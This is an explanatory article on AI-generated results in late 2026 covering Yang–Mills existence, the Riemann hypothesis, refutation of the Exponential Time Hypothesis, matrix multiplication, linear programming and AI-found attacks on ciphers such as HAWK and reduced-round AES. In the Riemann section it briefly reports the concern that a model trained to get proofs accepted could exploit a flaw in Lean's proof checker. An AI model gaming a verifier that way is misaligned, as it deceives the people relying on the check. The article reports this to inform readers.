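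Physicists have used the quantum version with great success for decades. They make approximations, or replace continuous space and time with a fine grid of points and simulate the theory on a computer. But nobody had proved that the results converge to a well-defined theory as the grid spacing shrinks to zero, so it was possible in principle that no consistent theory existed.

The Clay Institute's problem, set in 2000, has two parts. The first is to prove that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. OpenAI's model did this for the "pure" theory, which contains force-carrying particles but no matter. The second is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. A mass gap would help explain why the strong force, unlike electromagnetism, acts only over tiny distances. Computer simulations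 point clearly to a mass gap, but this part of the problem remains unproved.

A committee of five physicists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, agreed to examine the work. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, according to Lausson (2026), *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, but there was also a Lean version. The committee therefore concentrated on whether the definitions and the theorem in the Lean file were the standard ones, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained on November 3 in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*.

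The theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. A theory in which particles never affect one another also satisfies the usual axioms for a quantum field theory, so the theorem must prove more than the existence of a theory that satisfies them. The committee formulated stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction depends on.

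The committee had withheld the material during its review, and mathematicians objected. On November 25, Douglas and colleagues defended a short delay as useful but decided that a group like theirs should not set such a policy by itself. They released everything they had, marking the material they had not yet assessed. OpenAI's wider announcement also covered the strong force with matter included and "completions of the Standard Model", the theory of all known particles and of every force except gravity. The committee's verdict applies only to the pure theory.

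### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers thin out as numbers get larger, and a formula gives a good estimate of how many lie below a number x. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the errors in such formulas to the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. Its zeros are the inputs for which it returns 0. Apart from some that are easy to find, they all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Riemann hypothesized that these other zeros all lie on the centre line of the strip, where the real part is 1/2.

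Each zero adds a ripple to the count of primes. The ripple from a zero with real part b grows like x^b, so zeros further to the right would make the primes less regular. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below x = 10^24. If every zero has real part 1/2, the formula is off by at most about 10^12 at this size, ignoring smaller factors. If some zero had real part 0.9, the error could eventually grow as large as x^0.9, which is about 4 × 10^21 for the same x.

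AI's first advance was on the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that provably lie on the critical line. Norman Levinson had raised the proven share to a third in 1974, and Brian Conrey to two fifths in 1989. In 2026 someone at Anthropic asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt failed, but Claude raised the proven share from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic reports that two of its mathematicians validated the paper, and Claude also produced a formal proof.

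Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution. A single zero off the critical line would refute it. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would not be enough, because there are infinitely many zeros and a finite number of exceptions would be 0% of them.

One of OpenAI's October manuscripts took another approach, showing where zeros cannot be. Until then, mathematicians could rule out only a thin region along each edge of the strip, and these regions narrow towards zero width higher up. The new proof excludes every zero with real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8. That removes a quarter of the strip and limits the error at 10^24 to roughly 10^21. Leech and colleagues note that the manuscript came with a Lean proof of a statement only nine lines long, which left little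 room for mistranslation. They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined proving something this strong without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

The full proof followed on November 20, when Alpöge posted a four-page note (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). He and Claude had proved both Riemann's hypothesis and its generalisation to a family of related functions, which govern, for example, how evenly primes divide among those ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9. This took months of repeated attempts under expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from single prompts. Alpöge says that he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis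 passes independent checks*).

OpenAI's October release consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had set out on Xena what to check before trusting AI-generated Lean code: whether it compiles, whether it proves the right statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean itself. The last check matters because Lean's developers had recently repaired a flaw in the core program that checks proofs, and a model trained to get proofs accepted could learn to use such a flaw. Nobody had yet run these checks systematically on the October release.

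The organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day and announced "full confidence" in it. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement, which covers the original hypothesis, whose statement was already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code independently. At almost the same time, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written by hand and without a Lean version. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

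The proof's immediate value is that many theorems mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis now hold unconditionally. It does not threaten encryption, because knowing how regularly the primes are spread does not help anyone factor a particular large number.

Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that, as of November 25, the proof still had no complete explanation for human readers and the Clay Institute had not recognized it. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at a page a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 520 days. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects that extracting the main ideas will take years.

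## Which new algorithms and results about computation has AI produced?

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that 3-SAT takes exponential time, meaning that for some constant c above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in about 2^(cn) steps. Refuting the conjecture would require getting below 2^(cn) for every such constant, so even an algorithm that took 2^(n/1000) steps would not be enough. Most researchers did not believe a refutation was possible, as Chen, Scheder and colleagues (2013) noted. The best algorithms then known for formulas with long clauses were not much better than exhaustive search.

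Theorists used the hypothesis by translating one problem into another. Suppose a quick procedure turns any 3-SAT formula into a network whose points can be coloured with three colours, with no two linked points alike, exactly when the formula has a solution. If the network has only a few points for each variable and clause, a fast colouring algorithm would also give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. So if 3-SAT takes exponential time, three-colouring does too. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) write in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds if not thousands of published results rest on the hypothesis in this way.

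Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, dates the core discovery behind the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) to October 16, 2026. The first version of OpenAI's manuscript is dated the next day. On October 26 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations, and Anthropic published its own paper with a 3-SAT algorithm. Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, also reports that the two companies' models reached the result independently. A single lucky run is therefore unlikely to explain the discovery.

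### How the 3-SAT algorithm works

In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explain OpenAI's method by describing variables as on/off switches and clauses as rules. The algorithm counts the combinations of switch settings that obey every rule. If the count is above zero, the formula has a solution.

With 100 switches, exhaustive search tries 2^100 settings. If the switches formed two groups of 50 and no rule linked the groups, one could count the good settings of each group separately and multiply the counts. That takes only 2 × 2^50 trials. Hard formulas don't split like this because their rules link every part to the rest.

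The algorithm therefore works with a family of altered formulas, indexed by a parameter T. At T = 0, the formula is the original one. At certain other values of T, it almost splits into small separate parts, which makes counting easier. The count is a polynomial in T, so computing it at enough of these easier values determines the count at T = 0.

Dias and Lima give an example with three switches and two rules: switch 1 or 2 must be on, and switch 2 or 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings satisfy both rules. Replacing switch 2 in the second rule with a blend of (1 − T) times switch 2 and T times switch 3 changes the count to 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the two rules share no switches and can be counted separately. Switches 1 and 2 have three valid settings and switch 3 has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. The line has a slope of −2, so following it back from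 3 at T = 1 gives 5 at T = 0, the correct count.

On a large formula, some links between teams remain at every position of the dial. The algorithm handles them by trying every possible value of a few summaries, such as how many switches in a team are on. It also needs the slope of the curve and higher rates of change, which take a lot of computation. Making the teams smaller requires more summaries, and using fewer summaries requires more rates of change. The hard part of the proof is a construction that keeps the computation for all of this well below 2^n steps.

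This version has the slightly weaker running time from OpenAI's Lean file. An appendix to the manuscript reaches the stronger bound by a different method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

### Why nobody will run it

The threshold of 2^131,071 variables and clauses that Szeider calculated applies to the algorithm in the appendix. The algorithm in the main text is worse, because it remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables.

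Dias and Lima worked out how large an input must be before the proof in the appendix guarantees fewer than 2^n steps. For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the required size is a number with about 310 million digits. Voss reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats exhaustive search only above 10^10,000 variables, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

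Much of this comes from one constant in the exponent, which Dias and Lima put at about 600,000 for typical hard formulas. If someone reduced it to 3, the algorithm would be guaranteed to beat exhaustive search on formulas with at least about 8,000 variables, a size that occurs in practice. But exhaustive search on 8,000 variables takes 2^8,000 steps, so an algorithm could be enormously faster and still be too slow to use. The refutation also leaves open whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, which is the P versus NP question.

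### The review

OpenAI asked Impagliazzo, Paturi and the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to lead a review of its result. They took no payment and signed no confidentiality agreement, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Novaknown also reports that nobody had publicly confirmed the result by November 28, a month after the announcement.

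Novaknown also criticises the checking of Anthropic's proof. According to Anthropic's paper, AI models wrote the Lean version, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the printed proof. The criticism of that comparison is fair, since two copies of a model may misread a definition in the same way, but it does not affect Lean's own check of the steps.

Other researchers have started to rework the proof. On the day of the announcement, Shiva Kintali posted a simplified exposition of OpenAI's argument, which Cook summarises. This version gives a separate algorithm for each constant c, which is enough to refute the original conjecture. A month later, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Rewriting a proof in simpler terms is a useful way to check it. Brunner and colleagues already state without qualification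 that the hypothesis is false.

### What survives without the hypothesis

Brunner and colleagues argue that an older, weaker conjecture can support most of the decades of computer science research that a WIRED headline called irrelevant. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed this conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, in 1990. Brunner and colleagues show that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or in 2^(n^c) steps for any other fixed c below 1. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because their exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n and, for large n, stays above n^0.99 and every other such power.

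Most of the old results therefore need only a small correction. One such result concerns finding a round trip through every point of a network drawn without crossing lines. Translating a 3-SAT formula into such a network can square its size, so the old hypothesis implied that the problem takes about 2^√n steps for n points. The older conjecture still rules out solving it in 2^(n^0.49) steps. For 10,000 points, ignoring constants, the exponent drops from 100 to about 91.

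Theorists had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that certain problems need about 2^(k log k) steps, where k measures some feature of the input. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is too weak to rule out algorithms that take about 2^k steps for these problems. Szeider has proposed a separate conjecture to recover some of the stronger bounds.

The refutation also produces new algorithms for some other problems. One is vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network. It translates into 3-SAT efficiently enough that it can also be solved in subexponential time. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies an obstacle for problems whose solution must form one connected piece. A natural way to express connectedness among n points takes about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n more than cancels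 the algorithm's saving, which is less than √(log n).

### Matrix multiplication: 9/4, not 2

The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices can approach as n grows. The schoolbook method has an exponent of 3, and no method can get below 2 because it has to produce all n^2 entries of the answer. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that by 2024 researchers had found methods with an exponent of about 2.371, and that many expected the true value to be 2.

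On October 2, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is possible for multiplying matrices of complex numbers. The proof showed that fast methods exist without constructing one. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave an algorithm on October 27. Three days later, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave a self-contained proof that builds a block method like Strassen's and also works for whole numbers.

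At that point, later work might still have lowered 9/4 to 2. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam had shown that this kind of argument could not improve on 9/4, but another kind might have. On November 24, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can do better than 9/4.

The argument starts from the assumption that some method beats 9/4. Applying that method repeatedly would compress certain small computing networks that test whether the words in a list are all different. The networks would eventually become smaller than the minimum size set by another result released the same day, so the assumed method cannot exist.

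Earlier lower bounds were constant multiples of n^2, such as 2.5n^2, which is compatible with an exponent of 2. The new lower bound is n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2, which exceeds 2.5n^2 only when n is greater than 625. The bound is not useful at small sizes. For 4-by-4 matrices, it shows only that at least 12 multiplications are needed, while AlphaEvolve's method uses 48.

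The Lean version proves that the exponent is exactly 9/4 for methods that only add, subtract and multiply. Leaving out division makes little difference, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not improve the exponent in any infinite number system of the relevant kind.

Lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 divides the number of steps by about 5 for matrices with a million rows and columns, ignoring constant factors. An exponent of 2 would have divided it by a further 32. Each such matrix would take up eight terabytes at standard precision. Whether anyone would use the new method even at that size depends on the constant factors, and Maier expects no change to practical computing.

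### Linear programming and the simplex method

Also on November 24, OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in linear programming, which means finding the best value of a quantity under limits that all take the form of simple sums. Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls them the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

Suppose a workshop earns 3 dollars on each chair and 2 on each stool. It can make at most four items a day, including at most three chairs. On a graph with chairs on one axis and stools on the other, the possible plans fill a region with four corners. The best plan is always at a corner, in this case three chairs and one stool, for 11 dollars. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at one corner and moves along the edges to better ones until no neighboring corner is better. With thousands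 of products, the region becomes a polyhedron in thousands of dimensions.

The simplex method is fast in practice, but for most of its known rules for choosing the next edge, researchers have contrived problems that force an exponentially long walk. Other algorithms have guaranteed polynomial time since 1979, but their guarantee depends on how many digits the numbers in the problem have, so the same workshop problem with longer prices may need more steps. By contrast, the number of comparisons needed to sort a list depends only on how many items it has. A polynomial-time linear programming algorithm is called strongly polynomial if its number of steps likewise doesn't depend on the digits. In 1998 Stephen Smale included the search for one in a list of mathematical problems for the next century, and OpenAI's model found one.

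This settles whether such an algorithm exists, but no one has yet shown that it is useful in practice. Existing solvers handle problems with millions of variables, and real prices and quantities rarely have enough digits for the old dependence on digit count to matter.

The second result concerns the length of the path the simplex method takes along a polyhedron's edges. A cube in 100 dimensions has 2^100 corners, but at most 100 edges separate any two of them, because each edge changes one coordinate. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that every polyhedron has similarly short paths between its corners. Counterexamples disproved his exact bound but exceeded it only slightly. They did not disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that the longest of these shortest paths grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of dimensions and faces.

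OpenAI's disproof, which Lean has checked, shows that the distance between corners of a polyhedron can exceed any polynomial bound. Gil Kalai, who had worked on the problem for decades, reported it in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). In 1992 he and Daniel Kleitman had proved that the maximum distance grows at most quasi-polynomially.

As a result, no rule for choosing edges can make the simplex method take a polynomial number of steps from every starting corner. On some polyhedra, even the shortest path has too many steps. The method still usually finds a short path on the problems people solve in practice.

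### VP versus VNP

In 1979 Leslie Valiant posed a version of the P versus NP question for calculations that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its central example compares the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.

The determinant and the permanent of a grid of numbers are both sums with one term for every way of picking one entry from each row and column. For a 20-by-20 grid, each sum has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms. Cancelling entries one row at a time gives the determinant in only a few thousand multiplications. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, even though the two sums differ only in the signs of their terms. Valiant conjectured that VNP, a class of problems that includes the permanent, is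 larger than VP, the class of problems that can be solved in a polynomial number of arithmetic steps.

In December 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* reported two proofs of this conjecture. The permanent therefore has no general shortcut of this kind. P versus NP was still open on December 3. Valiant's version of the question does not cover algorithms that inspect and rearrange the individual digits of numbers.

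Impossibility proofs like this one can't speed up a program, but they can save people from searching for a method that doesn't exist. The 3-SAT algorithm and the faster matrix method show that better methods exist, but the input sizes they require or their constant factors make them impractical. Programmers who schedule deliveries or multiply matrices therefore have no reason yet to change their code.

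## What has AI found against ciphers and digital signatures?

AI's work on encryption has had quicker consequences than its work on algorithms. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced attacks that Anthropic researchers had found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. The next day, the designers of HAWK withdrew their digital signature scheme from a US standards contest.

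The table shows how many operations each attack needed before and after. The figures for the two larger versions of HAWK come from the technical paper, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026). The definition of an operation varies between rows, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Target | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
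| HAWK-256, a small version for practice | 2^64 operations | 2^38 operations |
| HAWK-512, proposed for real use | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024, proposed for real use | 2^288 | 2^182 |
| AES-128 cipher, 7 of its 10 rounds | Needs 2^105 chosen messages | Still needs them, but runs 200 to 800 times faster |
| LEA cipher, 13 of its 24 rounds | 2^86 | Under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 cipher, 6 of its 32 rounds | 2^90 | Practical to run |

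### HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It uses a lattice, a regular grid of points, with hundreds of dimensions or more. The same lattice has many descriptions. On paper, a grid of squares is easy to recognise even when it is described by two long slanting arrows instead of the sides of a square. Nobody knows a fast way to recognise such a grid in a thousand dimensions. A HAWK public key is a disguised description of a very regular lattice, and the private key undoes the disguise.

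This regularity made HAWK fast and compact. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) gives its signature size as 555 bytes and notes that many cryptographers saw it as a successor to Falcon, a lattice scheme closer to becoming a standard. On May 14, 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advanced HAWK and eight other schemes to the third round of its signature contest, according to *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (NIST, 2026). NIST liked HAWK's performance but asked for more analysis of the underlying mathematical problem.

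Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would make the attacker's problem much smaller, but they did not have one that worked against HAWK. Mythos Preview found one. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

Straznickas and Weis proved that an attacker can recover a HAWK-512 key by finding shortest vectors, the shortest steps from one grid point to another, in a 257-dimensional lattice. The time this takes still grows exponentially with the dimension, so larger keys would restore security. The attack is specific to HAWK and does not work on Falcon.

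Anthropic says the attack cuts HAWK's key strength in half. That is roughly right for the size of the hardest subproblem an attacker has to solve, but the bits of security fell by less, by between 28% (HAWK-512) and 41% (HAWK-256). A supercomputer performing 10^18 of the attack's operations a second would still need about ten million years to recover a HAWK-512 key. But the cryptographer JP Aumasson points out in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) that an appendix to the paper contains a speculative estimate of only 81 bits, which would reduce the time on the same machine to about four weeks.

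Anthropic had shown the attack to HAWK's designers in June. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company blog, reports that a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of its public announcement and that the designers withdrew HAWK about 12 hours later. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists the scheme as withdrawn. Doubling HAWK's parameters would have repaired it, but the designers said this would make it uncompetitive (The Hacker News, 2026).

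HAWK might not have lasted much longer anyway. Léo Ducas, one of its designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Someone working independently reached similar results later that week.

### A human attack on HAWK that AI helped refute

A month before Anthropic's announcement, four researchers published an argument that HAWK keys could be broken in polynomial time. If correct, this would have been a far more serious attack, because no practical increase in key size would have made the scheme secure. The argument rested on four plausible but untested assumptions, and the researchers said they did not yet claim a break.

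Saarinen set out to implement the attack with the help of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, using perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours. In a toy version of dimension 8, one crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials. In dimension 16, it failed in all 51. Those 51 failures mean little on their own, because even at the dimension 8 success rate, 51 trials had only about a 30% chance of producing a success. The better evidence is that a number that determines how rarely the step succeeds rose from about 242 to about 87,330 when the dimension doubled, far faster than the claimed polynomial running time allowed.

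One of the four researchers, Cong Ling, accepted the correction. After Anthropic's announcement, Ling told NIST's forum that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". One scheme is weak evidence for such a general claim, but AI had been faster than Ling's team twice in a month, once at finding an attack and once at finding a flaw in an attack. Finding such flaws also protects users, because a false alarm can push people away from a sound scheme.

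### Seven rounds of AES

AES has been a US standard since 2001 and is the most widely used secret-key cipher. The version with a 128-bit key has ten rounds. Cryptanalysts study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin, and each additional round makes an attack much harder. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) puts the best published attacks at about 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven.

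Mythos Preview improved an existing type of attack on seven rounds that saves computation by storing a huge table of intermediate results. It removed a stage that required the attacker to try 256 possibilities. The replacement is slower per attempt, but other savings more than made up for this. Anthropic estimates that the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster overall, a gain of about eight to ten bits, depending on how one measures running time.

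The attacker must also persuade the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 messages that the attacker chooses. At 10^18 messages a second, that would take more than a million years. The attack does not apply to the full ten-round cipher.

The HAWK result matters more for security because it ruled out a scheme that might have become a standard, while the AES result improved an attack that remains infeasible. Aumasson still finds the AES result noteworthy because new results on the cipher are rare. He suggests that the failure to find anything stronger may be more significant. That failure is mild reassurance at best, because a project of about a week with one model is little evidence of what a later model might find.

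### Running an attack and trusting one

Anthropic has published a program for the HAWK attack. Given a HAWK-256 public key, the program produces a working substitute for the private key in an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. It then signs a message and, according to The Hacker News, verifies the signature with NIST's reference software. Anyone with a suitable server can generate a new key and repeat the test.

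Nobody can test the attack on seven-round AES by running it in full. Anthropic's researchers ran the complete attack only on a miniature AES-like cipher with a 24-bit key. For seven-round AES, they measured parts of the attack separately and projected the total. If the parts interact in a way the projection misses, the gain could be less than 200-fold.

The model spent about a week on the attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident in the result. They were not cryptographers and spent several hundred hours learning enough of the subject to judge the attack. Specialists would presumably have needed less time, but there are few of them, and an AI company can generate candidate attacks on many ciphers at once.

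Anthropic's smaller findings include another attack that runs. LEA is an international standard cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages. This is a much larger improvement than the one on AES, and the researchers could test it by choosing a random key and recovering it. In July they were still working out how the attack's success varied from key to key. They also reported gains of less than a factor of ten against the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1. (A hash function condenses a file into a short fingerprint.)

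The model's attacks on AES, LEA and Serpent are faster than those people had already published for the same number of rounds. This helps in judging each cipher's security margin, but the attacks work only on versions with far fewer rounds than the full ciphers.

### Why secret-key ciphers may hold

Aumasson expects ciphers to remain secure. HAWK was broken because its lattice had a symmetry that an attacker could exploit. A good cipher has no such structure, because its designers deliberately mix operations that don't combine neatly, such as adding numbers and flipping bits, until the whole has no simple description. Aumasson quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who compares the result to a tractor driven into quicksand and then buried under cement, and doubts that more hours of machine intelligence alone will untangle it.

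Aumasson adds that nearly all attacks on ciphers rely on finding a change to the input that makes some change in the output slightly more or less likely than chance. Researchers have explored that idea for decades, often by running experiments and looking for statistical bias. He concludes that language models are unlikely to discover an entirely new class of attack.

The argument about structure is the stronger of the two. It explains why HAWK was more vulnerable than AES, and it implies that some newer hash functions with a clean algebraic design, such as Poseidon, are a greater concern. The argument from past exploration is weaker, because the HAWK attack also came from a well-explored area. Saarinen notes that HAWK's designers already knew most of the attack's ingredients.

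### How well models score on known and unknown weaknesses

CryptanalysisBench, which researchers at Anthropic, ETH Zurich and three other universities released in July, counts failures as well as successes. It contains 191 cryptographic schemes, mostly losing entries from four NIST contests. Of these, 49 have a published practical attack. For nearly all of the other 142, the researchers found none, so they test each of those in full and in three weakened versions.

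The model gets a scheme's source code and two hours to write an attack program. A separate computer holds the secret keys and answers only the queries that the rules permit. The program must then succeed against new keys. If the task is a yes-or-no question, the program must answer correctly in at least 17 of 20 rounds, which random guessing would achieve about once in 1,000 attempts.

GLM-5.2, an openly available model, broke 32 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, and Claude Mythos 5 broke 42. For the other 142 schemes, Mythos 5 broke 36% of the easiest weakened versions, 17% of the hardest weakened versions and 9% of the full schemes.

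Fluri and colleagues looked closely at the breaks of full-strength schemes in that second group. The five models they tested broke 14 between them:

- Ten had bugs in their reference software, which a correct program would not share.
- Two had specifications vague enough to permit an insecure program.
- Two had genuine flaws in their design: SpoC, a cipher for small devices, and KINDI, a public-key scheme with an error in its published security proof.

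As far as the researchers know, nobody had reported either design flaw before. Two models found the flaw in SpoC independently, so the discovery was probably not luck. But two new design flaws in 142 schemes is a modest yield, and neither scheme had won its contest.

Scores on the 49 known breaks rose steeply between generations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine, its successor Sonnet 4.6 broke 34 and Sonnet 5 broke 37. The larger Opus models rose more gently, from 30 to 34 to 36 over three versions. (Haiku 4.5, a small model, broke none.)

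The scoring may make the rise from nine to 34 look like a more sudden gain in cryptanalytic ability than it was. Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly identified the right weakness but failed to write working code to exploit it. Near misses score zero, so a moderate improvement in programming could turn many of them into successes at once.

A longer experiment supports the same conclusion. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, its score on the known breaks rose from 42 to 47. Across the benchmark, 57 failures became successes, and in about 49 of these the model had already found the weakness in the shorter run. Twelve successes became failures, which the researchers attribute to chance. A difference of two or three schemes between models therefore means little.

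Models may also remember published attacks from their training data. To test for this, the researchers used AIMer, a signature scheme whose best attack appeared in May 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. The published attack can recover a secret from 11 observations. Four of six models recovered the secret from 25 or more observations, using a simpler method, but none did so from 15 or 11. These four could work out an attack themselves, though a weaker one than the specialists'.

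### Evidence from outside the AI companies

Anthropic found the HAWK and AES attacks with its own model and helped build the benchmark, so independent work carries extra weight. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents propose, test and refine possible weaknesses in published cryptographic schemes. A researcher then decided whether the evidence amounted to a break. Eight published constructions did not deliver what their papers claimed, and three other targets yielded no attack.

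One of the eight was a commitment scheme, which is meant to work like a sealed envelope, but the person who sealed it could change the contents at will. Another was a voting protocol that failed to stop voters from proving to a briber how they had voted. Each failed because of how its designers had built on a hard problem, and the problem itself remained hard. These were research proposals that had received far less scrutiny than a contest finalist, let alone AES, so eight failures out of 11 is no guide to how many widely used schemes would fail.

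The work did not require deep expertise at every stage. In *AI grinding*, Olejnik describes collaborating on it without a doctorate in cryptography or mathematics. One of the broken schemes was a method for computing on encrypted data, submitted to a journal in May and published in August. Its flaw surfaced the day Olejnik began examining it. He found that attack ideas were plentiful and that most of the effort went into discarding bad ones.

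Aumasson asked language models to look for errors in security proofs from the 2026 Eurocrypt conference, and the models found problems in most of the proofs. A faulty proof removes a reason to trust a scheme, but it doesn't mean the scheme is insecure.

Saarinen's experiments with AI also produced an attack on practice keys for McEliece, a public-key encryption scheme that hides messages with error-correcting codes. An institute in the United Arab Emirates had offered prizes for breaking such keys, and the hardest one solved by the May 2024 deadline was labelled 83 bits. The new method recovered a key labelled 252 bits in about six minutes on a laptop. That label overstated the key's strength because it measured only the work needed for a crude exhaustive search. The method works only for particular settings and does not break Classic McEliece, the standardised version.

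### Weaknesses in deployed systems

None of the July attacks affected software in use, and Anthropic said no production system needed to change. But Grubbs (2026) recounts in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that on December 2 the US National Security Agency called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, citing AI companies' unpublished discoveries of weaknesses in deployed systems. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly acknowledged such weaknesses and said they would restrict access to the findings and withhold their methods.

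The agency's advice suggests that the weakness is in the older public-key schemes, not in ciphers such as AES. Aumasson had predicted in July that language models would not break any of the established schemes, but he argued in detail only about secret-key ciphers and hash functions. Without seeing the attacks or knowing how much computation they require, outside cryptographers cannot tell how many bits of security the affected systems have lost.

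## What did AI find about the lattice problems behind post-quantum encryption?

Most of the schemes due to replace today's public-key encryption rest on lattice problems. On November 30, 2026, two days before the NSA's call, Anthropic published four papers on these problems. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm that exploits the extra regularity in two of the new US standards. The algorithm can't break any key in use, but it weakens the case for trusting that regularity in the long run. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said the weaknesses in deployed systems are unrelated to these papers and do not affect the new standards.

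### What a lattice problem is

HAWK relied on the difficulty of recognising a disguised lattice, or grid of points. Another lattice problem is finding the grid point closest to a given spot. This is easy on graph paper, where the grid points are the crossings, because you can round each coordinate. For example, the crossing nearest to (0.4, 0.3) is (0, 0).

Now suppose you know the grid only through two long steps, (5, 8) and (8, 13). You can still reach every crossing by combining them forwards and backwards. Getting to (0.4, 0.3) takes 2.8 of the first step and −1.7 of the second. If you round these to 3 and −2, you land on (−1, −2), more than two squares from the right answer, (0, 0). In two dimensions you can quickly swap the long steps for short ones. In many hundreds of dimensions nobody knows a fast way to do this, even with a quantum computer.

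ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a signature scheme, rely on a version of this problem called learning with errors. In a small example, the secret is two numbers, s = 23 and t = 41, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. Then 17s + 58t is 69 and 64s + 9t is 41. If the owner of the secret published both equations, anyone could find s and t with school algebra. So the owner adds a small random error to each result and publishes 70 and 40 instead.

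An attacker can try every possibility when there are two unknowns, but not when there are hundreds. Eliminating unknowns by multiplying equations and subtracting them from one another also multiplies the errors, until they are too large for the attacker to recover the answer. The error-free results for all possible secrets form a grid of points, called a lattice. The published numbers are a point close to the lattice, and finding the secret amounts to finding the nearest lattice point.

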